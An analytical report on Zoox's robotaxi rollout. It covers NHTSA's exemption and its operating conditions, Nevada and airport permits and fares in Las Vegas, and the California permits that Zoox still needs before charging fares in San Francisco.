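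Zoox's departures from FMVSS 201 and 208 are probably small, though these standards look the most worrying on the list because they deal with protecting people in a crash. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists the standards the agency intends to revise for self-driving vehicles, and the planned changes to these two concern sun visors and warning labels. Zoox's application file also includes an airbag label. Cars normally carry that warning on the sun visor, so a vehicle without visors has to display it somewhere else.

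The inspectors found that the windscreens were not made of the required type of glass, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that this could pose a risk in a crash. Unlike mirrors, the glass still matters when a computer drives, because passengers can hit it. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the problem "a big screwup" and wondered what else crash tests might reveal. Zoox's reply to the newspaper dealt with mirrors, wipers, the defroster and the pedal, but not the glass. The overall test helped Zoox most on the glass, because NHTSA could weigh the windscreen against the rest of the vehicle's protection.

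### Safe equipment and safe driving

NHTSA found that the vehicle is as safe as one that complies with federal safety standards, but did not claim that it drives as safely as a person. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

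No federal safety standard yet covers how well a car drives itself. The existing standards cover the vehicle, while states traditionally test and license the driver. A Waymo car can therefore meet every federal standard and still make poor decisions at a junction. Neither Waymo's certification nor Zoox's exemption is evidence of how well the company's cars drive.

In a vehicle like this one, however, the two questions overlap. Engineers can measure its stopping distance without considering what triggered the brakes, but wipers are harder to separate from the driving. Wipers let the driver see in rain, so a vehicle can do without them only if its sensors and software can still detect the road. The ban on driving in bad weather limits the damage if they can't.

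NHTSA chose to judge the equipment before granting the exemption and supervise the driving afterwards. That seems reasonable when no agreed test of driving exists, but it relies heavily on the terms of the grant.

### Support and opposition

Zoox's supporters argued mainly that the exemption would serve the public interest. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, and the Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group, backed the application. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made the case more fully in its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, arguing that automated vehicles could save lives and create skilled jobs, and that companies needed a timely answer.

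But the Chamber asked for approval "presuming" that Zoox met NHTSA's safety requirements, so its letter supports the policy of granting exemptions more than it supports this vehicle.

The strongest objection came from TTD (2026), the transport workers' arm of the AFL-CIO union federation. It asked NHTSA to reject the application entirely unless Zoox provided comprehensive information that outsiders could verify. TTD worried, among other things, that an intruder might interfere with the vehicle's controls, a risk it considered different from, and in many ways greater than, the risks of cars with human drivers. If NHTSA approved the application, TTD wanted Zoox to keep operational control of the vehicles at all times and to report on its safety workforce.

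TTD's concern about verification was reasonable, because commenters who doubted Zoox's safety analysis could not check it. Zoox claimed confidentiality for parts of its application, its appendices and its answers to NHTSA, so the public could comment only on redacted versions. NHTSA could read the full documents, and companies do have legitimate trade secrets.

By granting the exemption, NHTSA rejected TTD's main request. The terms partly meet TTD's fallback demands by requiring Zoox to keep ownership of the fleet, have trained remote assistants available at all times and send NHTSA regular reports. There is less evidence that they address hacking, which does not appear in NHTSA's announcement or among the main conditions in a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

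### What Zoox may do, and on what terms

The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period, or 5,000 in all. *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, says this is the most the law allows. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time of a recall that July, so the federal limit is unlikely to hold it back soon.

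The two-year limit applies to making the vehicles, not driving them. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains that an exempted vehicle stays subject to the terms of the grant for its whole life. A robotaxi that Zoox builds in spring 2028 could therefore still carry passengers years later, as long as Zoox keeps to the terms.

Zoox may charge for rides but may not sell the vehicles to the public. It also needs state and local permission to collect fares. All its remote operators must work in the United States, and it must publish maps of where the vehicles run. The maps make its operations more transparent, because NHTSA had withheld the detailed operating areas in the demonstration letter after Zoox claimed they were confidential.

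Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists other conditions. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. Each month it must report events such as unexpected lane departures, traffic citations and ADS disengagements. After an incident, it must supply crash data, video and police reports within set deadlines. Many of these duties carry over from the demonstration exemption. The rule on child passengers seems to have loosened. Baker Donelson describes a ban on unaccompanied children under eight, whereas the earlier letter barred all children under eight.

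The most unusual term is the Operational Authorization, a separate document that sets out how and where the vehicles may operate. NHTSA used to attach conditions to Part 555 exemptions only rarely, and those conditions stayed the same for the life of the vehicles. It now argues that fixed conditions are a poor fit for self-driving cars, because a small, slow service may later expand to faster roads and new cities. If the exemption itself contained a speed limit or a map, NHTSA would have to predict years ahead what the software could handle.

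Under the new arrangement, Zoox can ask NHTSA to change the authorization to allow a wider area or a new capability. Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA may modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion, and may order the entire fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

Ending the exemption itself is more difficult. NHTSA would have to publish a notice and determine either that the exemption no longer served the public interest and the aims of the law, or that Zoox had obtained it with false or misleading information. Morrison told Reuters that the agency could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems. But the authorization gives the agency a quicker way to act, and a more proportionate one if the problem affects one city or kind of road.

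The drawback is less public input. People could comment on Zoox's application, but NHTSA's guidance does not provide for a comment period each time an authorization changes. The agency says it will put each new authorization in the public docket, and anyone may petition it to change or end the exemption.

Under its procedure, NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant, so Zoox could begin commercial service without waiting for another decision. No later authorization was publicly known by early December 2026. Zoox has nevertheless put its vehicle on streets in Atlanta and Santa Monica, neither of which was in the 2025 demonstration letter. The first authorization may already have covered those cities, or NHTSA may have permitted operations there separately.

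### The vehicles Zoox had already built

Zoox also faced a problem with the old wording of Part 555, under which an exemption covered vehicles "manufactured on and after the effective date", as NHTSA quoted it in an earlier letter. Taken literally, the grant would have let Zoox charge for rides only in vehicles it had not yet built. The existing fleet's demonstration exemption was due to expire on 4 August, four days after the new exemption began.

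NHTSA changed the regulation on the day the exemption took effect, using an interim final rule, which an agency puts in place before considering public comments. NHTSA removed the restriction on manufacturing dates and left its administrator to decide which vehicles an exemption covers. Sidley points out that vehicles with an earlier demonstration exemption can now qualify.

The rule allows NHTSA to include older vehicles but does not include them automatically. There is strong circumstantial evidence that NHTSA included Zoox's. AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption* reported that Zoox began charging in Las Vegas only ten days after the exemption started. Zoox could hardly have built a new fleet in that time, and Carscoops had reported in June that production of the new version had not begun. The first paying passengers therefore almost certainly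 rode in existing vehicles.

The change lets any manufacturer, not just Zoox, start production while its application is pending. The manufacturer bears the risk of a refusal, but NHTSA may find it harder to refuse a company that has already built hundreds of vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked for more time to comment on the rule, and NHTSA gave it another 30 days.

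### Rules that could replace the exemption

NHTSA wants to make exemptions like this one unnecessary. In March 2026 it proposed that the standards on defrosters and wipers no longer apply to self-driving vehicles without manual controls. In June it proposed changes to the braking standard. It also plans to revise the standards on lighting, mirrors, sun visors and warning labels.

According to Sidley, NHTSA is revising all eight of the standards in Zoox's exemption, seven of them through rules specifically about self-driving vehicles. FMVSS 205, the glass standard, is the only one missing from NHTSA's own list of such changes. The omission makes sense because removing the driver does not reduce the risk of injury from the windscreen, but it means Zoox may still need an exemption for the glass, or a different windscreen, after NHTSA has revised the standards that cover pedals and mirrors.

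None of those revisions would add a test of how a vehicle drives. On 10 March 2026 NHTSA began separate work on performance standards for the ADS itself. By law, such standards must be practicable and objective, with tests that manufacturers can use to make sure their vehicles pass. Such a test is straightforward to write for stopping distance but much harder for a judgement such as whether to pull out around a cyclist, which depends on what other road users are about to do.

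An international alternative already exists in a United Nations regulation on automated driving, which the United States voted for in June 2026. The draft required manufacturers to submit a safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles after deployment. Much of that approach involves assessing a company's evidence and reasoning, so NHTSA would still have to turn it into the objective tests required under American law. Zoox's reports will help with this. Baker Donelson notes that NHTSA attached the reporting conditions expressly to gather data for a national standard.

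In July NHTSA also announced A2SCEND, a $5 million research consortium to help develop the standards over three years. The agency said it was updating its technical guidance for self-driving companies for the first time since 2017. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. If the consortium's three years began with the announcement, they would end about six months after that, so NHTSA would have to write at least some of the rules before the research was finished.

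Zoox's exemption expires earlier than either date. If the standards that require a pedal and mirrors are still in force in the summer of 2028, Zoox will need a renewal to keep building its vehicle. If it files a complete application by 1 June 2028, at least 60 days before the exemption ends, the exemption will continue until NHTSA decides.

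## Las Vegas: paid rides and the airport

Las Vegas is the first and so far only city where Zoox has charged passengers. When the service opened there on 10 September 2025, rides were free and ran only between five places, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2025) listed as Resorts World, New York-New York, Luxor, Topgolf and Area15, an entertainment complex west of the Strip. Zoox had dedicated pickup zones at these sites and planned to have concierges on hand for first-time riders, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). Fortune (2025) put the initial fleet at about 50 vehicles, some of them in San Francisco.

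Zoox added the convention centre and most of the big Strip hotels in the spring of 2026. By August, Sphere and T-Mobile Arena had their own pickup and drop-off areas, the local television station KTNV reported. Zoox began charging fares on 10 August and offering airport rides on 3 September. *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas*, a page on the local blog Las Vegas Then and Now that dates from after the airport launch, lists sixteen stops, counting the airport as one.

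Zoox next expanded beyond the Strip. On 12 November, Focal News' *Zoox Robotaxis Roll Into Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026) reported that the service had reached downtown and the Arts District and now ran from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day. Zoox had also introduced an updated vehicle, probably the version it showed in June.

Anyone with the app can get a ride 21 hours a day, but riders on the Strip have to walk to a set pickup point. The blogger waited 35 minutes at the airport for a first paid ride, which is long for a trip to a hotel a few miles away. One wait on one day doesn't show how long riders usually wait, though.

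### Nevada's permissions

Zoox needed state and local approval as well as the federal exemption. In Nevada, one state agency regulates the vehicle and another regulates the passenger business. The airport also has its own rules.

The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the vehicle. It gave Zoox permission to test in Las Vegas in 2019, according to Hawkins (2019), more than a year before Zoox unveiled its purpose-built robotaxi. Companies testing on the state's roads must report any traffic incident to the DMV within ten days, according to *Tesla’s robotaxi plans for Nevada move forward with testing permit*. A robotaxi must also comply with Nevada's autonomous-vehicle law, chapter 482A, before a company may send it to a passenger.

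The Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) authorizes the paid service. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026), a separate law, gives the NTA its powers but bars it from regulating anything that chapter 482A already covers, so the NTA has little to do with how well the software drives. Most of its rules could apply to any taxi company. A company must carry at least $1.5 million of insurance per crash, inspect each vehicle before it enters service and at least once a year afterwards, and take payment electronically. It may not charge disabled passengers extra. If it has no wheelchair-accessible vehicle available, it must direct the passenger to a provider that has one, if such a provider exists.

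Zoox asked for no more than 100 vehicles in its first twelve months, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA)'s *Notice of Application* (2025). State regulations on Justia, a legal website, set a fee of $6,000 for a fleet of that size. The NTA initially granted Zoox temporary authority for up to 65 vehicles within a specified part of Clark County, "as free rides only", in its *Order and Permit* (2025), dated 18 June.

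This meant that two separate rules prevented Zoox from charging fares. When NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption that August, an NTA spokeswoman told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the state would issue a permit for paid rides once Zoox had submitted several outstanding compliance items. The NTA amended the permit in July 2026 to allow fares and up to 100 vehicles, according to *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026). Nevada's permission was already in place when the federal exemption took effect, which helps explain why Zoox began charging fares so soon afterward.

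The state permit caps Zoox at 100 vehicles, far below the federal limit of 2,500 a year. That cap reflects what Zoox requested more than any caution by Nevada. On 20 August, the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA, 2026) approved up to 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari Services. Tesla's approval makes it hard to believe Gioino's suggestion, made a day earlier, that the NTA was using Zoox's gradual rollout as a template for newcomers. Gioino based this on Tesla's interim permit, which covered only ten cars.

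The NTA's power to punish companies is also narrow. It can suspend or revoke a company's permit, or fine the company up to $100,000 per violation, if the company wilfully endangers the public in a way unrelated to chapter 482A. Bad driving is therefore mostly a matter for the DMV and NHTSA.

Local government has even less control, because Nevada law stops cities and counties from imposing special taxes on robotaxi companies or requiring local operating permits, although they can still require an ordinary business licence. A Clark County spokesperson complained to Gioino that the county does not authorise the vehicles but is "directly impacted" by them, and mentioned its fire department, its business licensing office and the airport. The airport is the only place where the county can refuse them.

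### The airport

Nevada law lets an airport require a robotaxi company to get a permit, pay a fee and meet any other condition for operating there. The Clark County Department of Aviation makes that decision for Harry Reid International. Zoox spent several months mapping and testing around the airport while it worked through the department's requirements, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*.

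Airport rides began on 3 September 2026, and Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) described the service as the company's first airport operation. At Terminal 1, passengers are dropped off at the departures level and picked up on Level 0, below baggage claim. At Terminal 3, drop-off and pickup are both on Level 0, outside baggage claim. Zoox goes from either terminal to several Strip resorts, the convention centre and Sphere, KTNV reported that day.

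Luggage goes on the cabin floor between the benches. This is easy for one person with a suitcase, but four passengers with a week's luggage would probably find it tight because they also need the floor for their feet.

Zoox was the only robotaxi company with the department's approval when the service opened. Waymo, Tesla and Aviari each need their own approval, even though their state permits include the airport in the approved area. Zoox may not have been the only robotaxi company serving the terminals for long, as the local blog has a picture that it captions as a Waymo dropping off a passenger at the airport.

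### What a ride costs

Zoox calculates its fares in much the same way as a taxi company:

fare = starting charge + (rate per mile × miles) + (rate per minute × minutes) + location fees and taxes

Location fees may apply at the airport, Sphere and T-Mobile Arena. Passengers see the full price before they book. Zoox bases it on the best available route, so passengers don't pay extra if the vehicle has to detour around a closed street.

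Nevada law also forbids a robotaxi company from taking a longer route than necessary, unless the route is consistent with the vehicle's operating area. So a vehicle that cannot use a fast road may legally take a slower one.

Zoox would not give its rates when it announced the fares, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026), but Nevada requires a company that charges fares to disclose its rates and its method on a website or in its app. Zoox did say it aims to compete with the "comfort" tier of ride-hailing services, which offers newer, roomier cars and costs about 20% to 40% more than a standard ride, according to The Star's *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026).

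The blogger's airport trip to the Bellagio hotel cost $28, while the same trip with a ride-hailing service usually costs the blogger about $20 plus a tip. A comfort-tier ride would then cost between $24 and $28. This rough comparison puts Zoox at the top of its target range, although the $28 may include an airport fee.

Tipping narrows the gap, because Zoox has no driver to tip. A 20% tip brings the ordinary ride to $24, which is still $4 less than Zoox. The blogger judged the two "essentially at parity" after tips, but at these prices that would take an $8 tip. The comparison is loose because the $20 is one person's usual price rather than a quote for the same hour, and ride-hailing prices vary with demand.

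### Rides through Uber

Zoox now reaches passengers through a second app, Uber's. Their March 2026 agreement was Zoox's first with another ride-hailing company. The companies planned to start in Las Vegas that summer and in Los Angeles by mid-2027 (Zoox and Uber, 2026). Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026) described the agreement as multiyear and noted that the companies did not disclose how they would share revenue.

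The Las Vegas service began on 16 November, rather than in the summer as planned. Uber customers cannot order a Zoox vehicle directly. Anyone who requests an UberX, Comfort, Electric, Comfort Electric or Wait & Save ride may get one, and switching on autonomous rides in the app's preferences improves the odds (Technopolis News, *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas*, 2026). Uber charges nothing extra for a driverless vehicle, and the areas covered include the Strip, Downtown and the Arts District (Kommersant, *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей*, 2026).

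Somebody who books through Zoox pays roughly a comfort-tier fare, while somebody who orders a basic UberX and gets a Zoox robotaxi apparently pays the UberX fare. If the comfort tier costs 20% to 40% more, the Uber customer saves about 17% to 29%. In return for the higher fare, the person using Zoox's app knows which vehicle will arrive. Zoox may be accepting less per Uber trip to gain access to Uber's customers, but nobody outside the two companies can tell without knowing how they split the revenue.

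The deal may also affect how many vehicles Zoox can run. InsideEVs linked the 1,000-vehicle Aviari permit to Uber and reported that Uber would use it with its partners Zoox and Motional, a self-driving company owned by Hyundai. Nevada law allows permit holders to collaborate. It is not clear whether a Zoox vehicle on an Uber trip counts towards Zoox's limit of 100 vehicles or Uber's limit of 1,000. If it counts towards Uber's, Zoox could run more than 100 vehicles without applying for a larger permit.

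### Why a resort district suits an early service

Las Vegas appeals to Zoox mainly because so many people there want to go to the same few places. The city had 38.5 million visitors in 2025, or about 105,000 a day, according to Gioino's figures. Many arrive without a car and travel between a few dozen hotels, theatres and arenas. Zoox could serve some of them with only five stops at first, which would be almost impossible in a suburb.

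Hotels also have forecourts, where a robotaxi can stop without blocking a traffic lane and the owner can put up signs and assign staff. MGM Resorts owns seven of the sixteen stops on the blog's list, so one agreement can settle the arrangements at nearly half of them. Technopolis News reported that in November, Uber and Zoox became MGM's ride-hailing and robotaxi partners in Las Vegas under a multi-year deal, and that they will work with MGM on pickup points and signs.

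Visitors may also put up with a wait or a slightly high price that they would resent on the way to work. One of the first airport passengers told KTNV that a friend had taken a Zoox to a Backstreet Boys concert, and that she had planned to try it on her own trip a few weeks later. For her, the ride was partly an attraction.

Las Vegas roads can be difficult to drive. A Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter rode with Zoox co-founder Jesse Levinson from Resorts World to Topgolf, along the Strip, Harmon Avenue and Koval Lane. During the ride, a pickup truck ran a red light that the Zoox had stopped for two seconds earlier. The city also has event crowds and traffic late into the night. Experience with these conditions should be useful in other cities, and so should the airport work, although every airport has its own layout and authority to satisfy.

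Much of the rest will not apply in other cities. Residents of an ordinary city want to be picked up near home, where there is no forecourt or concierge and perhaps no legal place to stop. They will also compare the price with other options every day, while tourists may do so once a holiday. Las Vegas rarely has the heavy rain, snow and fog in which the demonstration vehicles could not drive. Nevada law also keeps local objections largely out of the process, which Zoox cannot count on in every state.

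### Since fares began

Zoox had not published a count of its paying passengers in Las Vegas by early December 2026. The best-known totals, more than 3 million miles and nearly 1 million riders, date from just before fares began, so they reflect demand for free rides. Gioino attributed both totals to Las Vegas alone, but Axios and KTNV report them as combined totals for Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami.

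Evidence of paying demand since then is indirect. KTNV saw dozens of people taking rides on the first day of airport service. Zoox has since added districts and joined Uber, which would have been less likely if passengers had stopped riding in August. But it agreed to the Uber deal five months before it charged anyone, so the expansion is weak evidence.

Supply may be the tighter limit for now. Gioino reported about 50 Zoox vehicles on the Strip in August. If each made two trips an hour throughout the current 21-hour service day, with no breaks for charging or cleaning, the fleet would provide 2,100 trips a day in a city that receives about 105,000 new visitors daily. Zoox could therefore fill its vehicles at a premium price without learning much about what most visitors would pay.

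Zoox also has more competition than it did in the summer. Waymo now operates in the city. Motional began offering rides through Uber in March with a person supervising in the car (Major, 2026, *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*) and removed that person on 2 December (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) confirmed that these rides also cost nothing extra. An Uber customer who prefers a driverless vehicle may now get a Motional instead of a Zoox, so Zoox is competing with Motional for the extra trips that Uber was supposed to bring it.

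Each robotaxi company must report the previous year's business to the NTA by 15 May and pay an annual assessment based on its revenue in Nevada. Zoox's report for 2026, due in May 2027, will be the first to include fares. The state will therefore have better figures before the public does.

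## San Francisco: a larger area and California's permits

Zoox's robotaxis now serve much of San Francisco, but in early December 2026 the rides were still free and only people from the waitlist could book them. Nevada had approved fares before the federal exemption took effect. California requires two further permits, and Zoox is still at the testing stage there.

### How the service area grew

Chief executive Aicha Evans has said that Zoox began testing in San Francisco in 2017, though the company's 2024 statement gives the date as 2018. For seven years Zoox used converted cars with a safety driver. Its purpose-built robotaxi arrived in November 2024, starting in SoMa, the district south of Market Street. The Robot Report wrote that only employees could ride at first.

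By October 2025, employees' friends and families could ride in parts of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District, according to GrowSF's *Zoox Launches Select Passenger Rides in San Francisco* (2025). The Explorers launch on 18 November covered most of those three neighbourhoods. Explorers could type in an address or drop a pin, while riders in Las Vegas travelled between fixed stops. The vehicle might let Explorers out a short walk from their destination, and the app could then give directions. Three weeks after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that Zoox was opening the waitlist slowly.

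The larger area Zoox promised in March 2026 would stretch from the Marina in the north to Noe Valley and include Mission Bay and Dogpatch along the bay, according to ABC7 News' *Zoox is expanding to more neighborhoods in San Francisco. Here's where* (2026). Employees would get access to the added streets first, followed by Explorers.

Passengers probably began using those streets around the start of May. Robotaxi companies must send the state quarterly reports on their passenger service, and the data site Platform Aeronaut has compiled Zoox's for the first half of 2026. Dividing the reported miles by the number of trips gives these averages:

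| Month (2026) | Trips | Average trip, miles | Average drive to the pickup, miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5,476 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| February | 7,441 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| March | 11,036 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| April | 10,209 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| May | 12,856 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| June | 13,386 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Trips stayed the same length for four months and then became about 50% longer, as would be expected with a larger service area. The figures cover all of California and do not separate Explorers from employees, so they cannot show when Explorers got access. In June, Zoox made about 3,100 trips a week, roughly 1% of the number of paid trips Waymo made in the state, and carried an average of 1.2 passengers per trip.

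Zoox extended its service area again in December. Maxwell (2026) reported on the 7th, in *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*, that it had added Parkmerced, Bayview, the Sunset, the Richmond, West Portal, the Presidio, the Haight and Bernal Heights. The vehicles now run from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. every day, two fewer hours a day than in Las Vegas.

Zoox has expanded well beyond the area it promised in March, including into the kind of residential district where it said then that many of its competitors had started. It still seems to fall short of covering the whole city, which Bloomberg News reported as its target for the end of the year. Neighbourhoods missing from both the March and December lists include the Excelsior and Visitacion Valley, on the city's southern edge.

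Zoox still has a waitlist in San Francisco. Only Explorers can book rides in the enlarged area, and Zoox has given no date for admitting everyone else. People who are still waiting can visit a Zoox lounge in Union Square and take a free ride that loops back to where it started.

The waitlist may not be entirely Zoox's choice. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) reported that WeRide, another company in the state's pilot programme, is not allowed to carry the general public. Zoox's permit does not itself contain this restriction, but it requires the company to follow the programme's general rules.

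### Two regulators and six permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a self-driving vehicle may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service, including fares. It licenses robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, a category that also includes limousine firms.

A company usually moves back and forth between the two agencies, because each CPUC permit depends on one from the DMV. Zoox holds the first four permits in this table:

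| Permit | Regulator | What it allows | Zoox's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Tests on any public road in the state | Holds it |
| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Free rides with a safety driver | Holds it; first permit in 2018 |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests without a safety driver in an approved area | Holds it; first permit in 2020 |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Free rides without a safety driver | Holds it; on its permit by February 2024 |
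| Deployment | DMV | Commercial operation in an approved area | Still needs it |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Fares for rides without a safety driver | Still needs it |

The CPUC also has a deployment programme for cars with a safety driver, but Zoox cannot use it for its purpose-built vehicle, which has no driver's seat.

In December 2018, Zoox became the first company to get a CPUC permit for passenger service in self-driving cars. KQED reported that Zoox planned at the time to launch a fully autonomous service by the end of 2020. Instead, in September 2020 it got permission to test two vehicles without safety drivers in part of Foster City, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Issues Zoox Permit to Test Driverless Cars without Humans* (2020).

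Zoox applied for the later driverless pilot on 19 July 2023, according to its *Request for Exemption to Requirement for Commercial Registration*. The programme appears on CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2024), which the commission signed seven months later.

To get a deployment permit from the DMV, Zoox must show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The DMV tightened its rules in April 2026. A company with light vehicles must now complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It must also submit a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

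Mileage should not hold Zoox back. Its zero-emission vehicles, presumably the purpose-built robotaxis, covered almost 68,000 miles in the state's passenger programmes in June alone. The safety case is harder to judge. Zoox published its method for making that case in August, but Axios pointed out that the method relies on the company's own assumptions and is not an independent certification. The DMV will have to decide whether those assumptions are sound.

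The two agencies also collect different data. Each year the DMV publishes test mileage and the occasions when a safety driver took control, as in its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). The takeover data is of little use for assessing a vehicle in which nobody can take control. The CPUC's quarterly reports are more useful for assessing Zoox because they cover trips, charging, complaints and stoppages, with some figures broken down by census tract.

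### Why the federal exemption did not allow fares

NHTSA's exemption ended the federal ban on fares, but California has its own ban. CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2025), the latest version of Zoox's permit, does not authorise "any monetary compensation" for rides in test vehicles. On the day NHTSA announced the exemption, Quartz (2026) reported that Zoox still needed deployment permits from both California agencies.

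Zoox's robotaxis run on manufacturer's plates, which California intends for tests and demonstrations. The CPUC has exempted the vehicles from commercial registration, but only during the pilot, so Zoox will have to register them commercially before it can charge passengers.

Federal exemptions have still helped Zoox in California. The CPUC requires a 19-point inspection that includes wipers, mirrors, the speedometer and front-seat adjustment, none of which the robotaxi has. In December 2024, Zoox asked to skip those items, stating that the vehicle met every applicable federal standard. It could no longer rely on that claim after NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption, and it sent the commission a new request ten days later.

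In that letter, Zoox (2025) argued that California excuses self-driving vehicles from carrying such equipment if they comply with federal rules, and that an exempted vehicle does comply. This partly answers law professor Matthew Wansley, who had questioned California's tolerance of the vehicle, but it does not explain why the state accepted Zoox's own certification for so long.

Rides in San Francisco were still free in August, when Road to Autonomy listed Zoox as a pilot participant. TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) reported free rides in September, as did Martin's *Llegan a las calles autos sin asiento para el conductor* (2026) in October. In December, Maxwell still described the Explorers' rides as free. Zoox is very unlikely to have gained permission to charge unnoticed, because it would need to file a public application and win a commission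 vote.

### What Waymo had to submit

Waymo is the only company that charges for driverless rides in California, so its applications are the best guide to what Zoox faces. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the latest application on 14 August 2026 and gave its reasons in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

The central document is a Passenger Safety Plan, in which the company explains how it will protect people when no driver is present. It must cover hostile individuals inside and outside the vehicle, safety instructions for riders, finding and boarding the right car, contact with staff during a trip, and complaints. A company that wants strangers to share a ride must also explain how it would prevent harassment and assault. All these measures must work for disabled passengers. The CPUC does not retest the driving, because that is the DMV's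 job.

The driverless pilot also requires a safety plan, so Zoox will have one to build on. But Waymo's experience suggests that staff may want more detail than Zoox first provides.

The DMV approved a larger area and a new vehicle for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo applied to the CPUC on 28 January. The public had 20 days to respond. The commission received 29 letters of support and two protests, from San Diego's transit agency and the agency's taxicab committee. On 1 May, staff asked how Waymo kept unaccompanied minors out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo replied two weeks later. Approval came three months after that, and Waymo could begin charging in the new areas the same day.

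The commission's earlier decisions on Waymo were mostly quicker:

| What Waymo wanted | Filed | Approved | Days | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its first driverless fares | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 | Commissioners |
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 | Staff |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | Staff |
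| More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 | Staff |

Zoox needs a first approval, so the 241-day wait is the closest precedent. If Zoox got its DMV permit and applied to the CPUC in mid-December 2026, the same wait would put its first San Francisco fares in mid-August 2027. The commissioners may move faster now that they have granted a first approval before, but they have never approved fares for a vehicle without a steering wheel, and Zoox still needs the DMV permit. Axios reported in August that Zoox planned to extend paid rides to San Francisco, but gave no date.

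### The city's demands and Zoox's answers

San Francisco cannot veto the service. San Diego's transit agency argued in its protest that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis come, and that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys. CPUC staff replied that local control belonged in the commission's wider rulemaking and that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility. San Francisco would get the same answer if it raised those points against Zoox.

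The city's agencies have therefore submitted comments in the rulemaking. The comments cover all robotaxi companies, but Zoox has replied to many of the same questions. On 4 September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed rules in the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). These rules have no legal force unless the commission adopts them.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and manages its streets, wants companies in the pilot to disclose their operating areas publicly. Zoox argued that the commission needed no new disclosure because the DMV already reviews this information. Baker sided with the city, so Zoox would have to submit a map, along with its hours, road types, speeds and weather limits, and report any change within one business day. This would add little work, since the DMV already publishes much of the same information and the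 federal exemption also requires maps.

The parties disagree more about suspended permits, a sensitive issue in San Francisco. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, less than three months after the CPUC had let the company charge for driverless rides. Zoox wants its CPUC pilot permit restored automatically once the DMV restores its DMV permit, unless the suspension concerned passenger safety. The SFMTA and San Francisco International Airport want staff to restore permits only for cars with safety drivers, and only if the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the commission. The commissioners would therefore decide whether to restore Zoox's driverless permit after any suspension. Baker's proposal is closer to Zoox's position because it would let staff restore a permit after seeing evidence that the company had fixed the problem.

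The driverless pilot also doesn't allow airport trips for now. Zoox wants them allowed if the airport consents, while the city's taxi workers want limits that could include a ban from the terminals. Baker would allow the trips once a company has the airport's written permission and has added airport risks to its safety plan. Staff would publish that permission, a step Zoox opposed. The airport could still refuse, as Harry Reid International could in Las Vegas.

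Zoox recalled its fleet in July after a robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene. The recall report gave no location, but Maxwell noted that San Francisco's fire department had dealt with a garage fire in a Mission District alley on 20 June. The incident may therefore have happened in San Francisco, but this is unconfirmed.

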